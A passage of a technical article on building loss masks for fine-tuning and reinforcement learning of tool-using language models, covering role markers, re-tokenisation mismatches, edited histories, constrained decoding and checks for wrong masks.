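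The second row covers tokens the policy cannot choose. When an agent's turn begins, the software has already written the header and, for some models, an empty reasoning block. NVIDIA has a setting that removes these tokens from the loss, but it is off by default.

End-of-turn markers have caused more trouble. GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, two open models, have no marker that closes an assistant turn. They stop by generating the marker that opens the next message. That marker formally belongs to the tool or the user, so the usual role mask excluded it from the loss. As a result, SFT taught the models to write tool calls but did not teach them to stop in any turn before the last.

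In *feat(glm): make next-message role marker trainable after assistant turns*, library maintainer hallerite (2026) reports the result in a fine-tuned GLM model, which put between 50 and 283 tool calls into a single turn and solved 25.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The code change, merged in May 2026, flags the role marker after an assistant turn as sampled, and this flag alone sets the mask when the user supplies no role filter. Retraining the model was left as a planned test, so the diagnosis is supported by a convincing mechanism but not by a before-and-after comparison.

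An automated reviewer pointed out that users who did supply a role filter still lost the marker. By version 0.2.0 in October, Prime Intellect had assigned the marker to the assistant's message, so a role mask now includes it too. In late November, the prime-rl manual still described SFT masking as role-based.

In SFT, the policy sampled none of the stored text, so the flag can only mark what a model would have to generate at that position. A teacher's step in the assistant role therefore still gets a 1, and a trainer who wants to exclude it has to mask that message manually.

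In reinforcement learning, the GLM marker is flagged 0 if software has to add it because the policy never produced it. The same token in the same place is flagged 1 in SFT because, as hallerite explains, the SFT mask marks what the model should produce, while the reinforcement learning mask marks what it did produce.

The library also does not let the calling program append an assistant message to a run in progress. If a teacher writes a step, the program has to format the conversation again, and everything before the policy's next turn becomes a masked prompt. The teacher's step therefore gets a mask value of 0, as an origin mask requires.

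Prime Intellect permits only the cross-entropy loss on trajectories generated entirely by another model, and rejects any configuration that would use them in the policy gradient. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise treats a teacher's trajectories as suitable for SFT but not for on-policy reinforcement learning.

A token's origin can also include which version of the policy wrote it. In prime-rl, the generating software labels each token with the version that sampled it, and the trainer masks tokens more than eight versions old. A month earlier, the documented behaviour was to drop the whole trajectory, including its recent turns.

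### The same text with different tokens

An origin mask assumes that the tokens in the training sequence are the ones the policy sampled. They can differ even when the text is identical. The manual for version 0.1.6 of *renderers* has an example from a piece of Python code:

| Step | Text pieces | Token ids |
|---|---|---|
| The policy samples three tokens | `json`, `p`, `enderer` | 2164, 79, 50586 |
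| Software decodes them to read the tool call | `jsonpenderer` | |
| Software encodes the updated conversation | `jsonp`, `enderer` | 55137, 50586 |

The tokeniser can split the same letters in several ways, and a shifted space nearby can change the split. The software has to decode the policy's tokens to find out which tool to run. The error comes from building the training sequence out of the decoded text, not from the decoding itself.

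The loss now falls on `jsonp`, which the policy never sampled. If the run succeeded, the update makes `jsonp` more likely but does not directly reinforce the policy's choice of `json` followed by `p`. If the trainer matches stored log-probabilities by position, it compares the log-probability of `enderer` with the one stored for `p`, and every later comparison is also off by one token. If it recomputes them with the old policy, every ratio starts at 1, so the ratios don't reveal the error.

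Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) lists the symptoms as odd training curves, occasional jumps in the loss and, eventually, an error about mismatched array shapes.

Sometimes the text changes too. A policy writes `false` in a tool call, the software turns it into a Python value, and the template prints that value as `False`. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model working on software tasks, roughly half of 64 runs broke this way in a single training step.

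Correcting the training sequence afterwards may not be possible. If the software re-encoded the history before every turn, the policy generated its second turn after `jsonp`. The first turn needs `json` and `p` as targets, while the second needs `jsonp` as context, and one sequence cannot hold both. In such cases, prime-rl starts a new training sample where the tokens diverge.

### Token-in, token-out

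The remedy is to keep the sampled token ids throughout, a practice called token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's version appends the policy's tokens directly to a running list. It decodes a copy to find the tool call, then discards the copy. It encodes only the tool's reply and extends the mask as it appends those ids, so it never has to search for message boundaries.

The tool reply also needs the template's markers around it. To get them, the software formats a dummy conversation with and without a tool reply and keeps the difference. This works only if adding the reply leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block in front of only the last assistant message, so the block disappears once a tool reply follows. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

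Prime Intellect had already tried a similar subtraction and replaced it with code specific to each model. Its dummy conversation began with an assistant message, which caused an error in some Qwen3.5-style templates. Other templates produced the wrong tokens without an error.

Hugging Face's dummy includes a user message, which should avoid that error, and Qwen3.5 passed its test. But the test uses only one invented conversation and appends only tool replies. An agent that receives human corrections during a run also needs user messages appended, and some templates delete old reasoning when a user message arrives. The model-specific code has an advantage for such runs.

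Hugging Face and Prime Intellect also differ on cut-off turns. Hugging Face considers them harmless because the run ends there and the sampled tokens are already in the list. That is right when the limit applies to the whole run. When a limit cuts off one turn and the agent continues, the software has to add the missing closing marker. Prime Intellect's code adds it and excludes it from the loss.

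### Summaries and deleted reasoning

Many agents deliberately edit their own history. Coding agents replace dozens of old turns with a summary when the context fills up, and some templates drop the reasoning from earlier turns. Hugging Face argues that the training objective is then undefined, because no sampled trajectory matches the edited history. It advises treating everything up to the last edit as prompt and training only on what follows. With regular edits, that can leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

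Policy-gradient theory allows more than this. Let $c_t$ be the exact tokens the policy read before writing turn $a_t$. The derivation for ordinary trajectories goes through unchanged with $c_t$ in place of the full history:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

The rule that turns the old history into $c_t$ may delete or replace anything, as long as the rule does not depend on $\theta$. As before, a summary the policy wrote counts as one of the turns $a_t$. Each turn remains trainable in the context in which the policy wrote it, but a ratio computed on one stitched-together sequence that the policy never read is meaningless.

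| Change to the history | Log-probabilities that remain valid | What the policy gradient can train |
|---|---|---|
| The policy summarises it | The summary's, given the old history; later turns', given the summary | The summary and all turns, in separate samples |
| Another model summarises it | Each turn's, given what the policy read at the time | All turns, but not the summary |
| The template deletes old reasoning | Each turn's, with the reasoning present or absent as it was at the time | All turns and their reasoning, in separate samples |
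| Software repairs a tool call | The original call's, in its original context | The original call, but not the repaired one |

Suppose an agent takes three turns, writes a summary, and takes two more turns. Hugging Face's rule trains only the last two turns. Two samples can cover all five turns and the summary. The first sample contains the original history and ends with the summary, and its targets are the first three turns and the summary. The second starts from the summary, which has a mask of 0, and trains the last two turns. If the summary were also a target in the second sample, the trainer would change the probability of writing it without the original history in context.

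prime-rl begins a new sample whenever a prompt does not extend the previous tokens exactly, and it treats the hand-off between an agent and a sub-agent the same way. Every target token in the batch has equal weight by default, so the split does not change how much a turn counts, but it increases computing time. If each of five equally long turns needs its own sample, the trainer processes 15 turn-lengths of text instead of 5, because each sample repeats the earlier turns.

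Deleted reasoning is easier to mishandle because the visible conversation still looks complete. Suppose the policy writes a command with probability 0.9 after reasoning about it, and the template later removes the reasoning. If the trainer scores the command in the shortened history, its probability might be 0.3, and the ratio of the new probability to the old one would be about 0.33 before any update. Restoring the reasoning everywhere is also a mistake, because the trainer would then score later turns with reasoning that the policy could not see when it wrote them.

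SFT has a similar problem when a template formats a finished conversation all at once. The template may leave out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the loss then trains the model to act in those turns without reasoning. NVIDIA recommends combining its option for dropping old reasoning with one that trains only on the last turn.

Some templates remove earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. A request for a summary usually arrives as a user message, so with these templates the model summarises its actions without seeing why it took them. According to the manual for version 0.1.6, such summaries are noticeably worse, and a setting is available to keep the reasoning. If the reasoning was removed before the policy wrote the summary, the summary needs a separate training sample with the reasoning also removed.

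Prime Intellect also advises checking, before a summary replaces anything, that the model stopped normally, wrote some final text and made no tool call. Rejected attempts should stay in the training records.

Repairs by the agent software are harder to trace. The coding agent opencode, for example, can change a call to `Bash` into `bash`, or replace it with an "invalid" call and an error message. The policy then continues from a call it did not write. Careful tokenising does not help if the software does not record the edit.

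### Output constrained to a format

Software can also restrict the policy while it writes. It may allow only tokens that keep the output valid in a data format such as JSON, or only the $k$ most likely tokens. If $S$ is the set of allowed tokens, the policy's output comes from

$$\mu(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in S}\pi_\theta(v)$$

Suppose the policy would open its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and with a brace 20% of the time, but the format permits only the brace. The brace then appears every time. A trainer that uses the unrestricted probability of 0.2 for both the old and the new policy gets a ratio of 1 and treats the brace as if the policy had chosen it freely. Successful runs then make the brace more likely, and failed runs make it less likely.

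More generally, the two ways of scoring a restricted token have different averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla\log Z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{Z}\Big] = 0$$

With the unrestricted score, a constant advantage no longer cancels. It pushes the policy toward the allowed tokens when positive and away from them when negative. Dividing each allowed token's probability by $Z$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, makes the constant advantage cancel again. A forced token then always has probability 1, so its gradient is zero and it needs no separate mask. Choices that the format leaves open, such as `true` or `false`, remain trainable.

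To do this, the trainer needs to know $S$ at every position. For one of its losses, prime-rl can record the tokens that a top-$k$ limit allowed and divide by their total probability in training. The same arithmetic would apply to a format restriction, but Prime Intellect documents it for top-$k$ and top-$p$ sampling, not for formats.

Stored log-probabilities may be computed before or after the restriction is applied, and a software update can change which. A post on the forum for vLLM, a program for running models, reports such a change (*Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*). Switching back made no visible difference to the reward in that case, so the mismatch was probably small. A mismatch should matter much more when a format rules out most of what the policy would otherwise write.

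The corrected gradient is right for a policy that will always run under the restriction. It trains the policy to choose well within the format but not to produce the format unaided. If the deployed agent will run without the restriction, the forced tokens can go into an SFT loss instead.

### Checks that catch a wrong mask

Verma recommends recording who produced each span when the software creates it, and then testing every sequence before training:

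| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The mask is as long as the token list | The template or tokeniser does not match |
| At least one token is a target | Training on nothing |
| Tool results are all 0 | The model learns to invent tool output |
| The assistant's tool calls are 1 | The model never learns how to issue a command |
| User and system messages are 0 | The model imitates its prompt |
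| Text the model generates freely can be parsed | The loss falls while the output is broken |

The second check matters for Qwen3.5 because its template lacks the markers that TRL uses to find assistant text. Depending on the TRL version, training on assistant messages either stops with an error or continues with a mask of all zeros. Verma fixes this by adding the markers to the template by hand. A change by erictang000 added checks for mask length and empty masks to SkyRL, another training library, but an empty mask there produces only a warning.

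Verma also suggests decoding one trajectory and looking at the mask laid over the text, which takes about thirty seconds. Prime-rl's dashboard can show the mask and the advantage for each token.

None of these checks would flag the teacher's step in the `pytest` run, because both the 50-token mask and the 30-token mask pass. If the teacher had issued a command, the fourth check would require the wrong value. To catch this error, the trainer has to compare the mask with the record of who wrote each span.

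Re-tokenisation can also go undetected, because the software usually builds the mask from the new tokens, so the mask and the tokens have the same length. The direct test compares each token id at the target positions with the id the policy returned during generation.

Checking token ids can't detect a wrong context, because the ids are still correct, so another test is needed. Prime-rl logs how far the trainer's probabilities differ from those recorded during generation, grouped by the number of updates between generation and training. With no updates in between, only small numerical differences should remain, so a large difference would suggest that the trainer is scoring tokens in a context the policy was never given, or under different sampling settings.

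Training software can apply a correct mask wrongly when it computes the loss. Verma describes a TRL bug that occurs when the trainer uses one ratio per response with certain loss settings. TRL copies each response's single value across its mask, which multiplies the advantage by the number of unpadded tokens. Long responses then dominate training, even though every check on the mask still passes.
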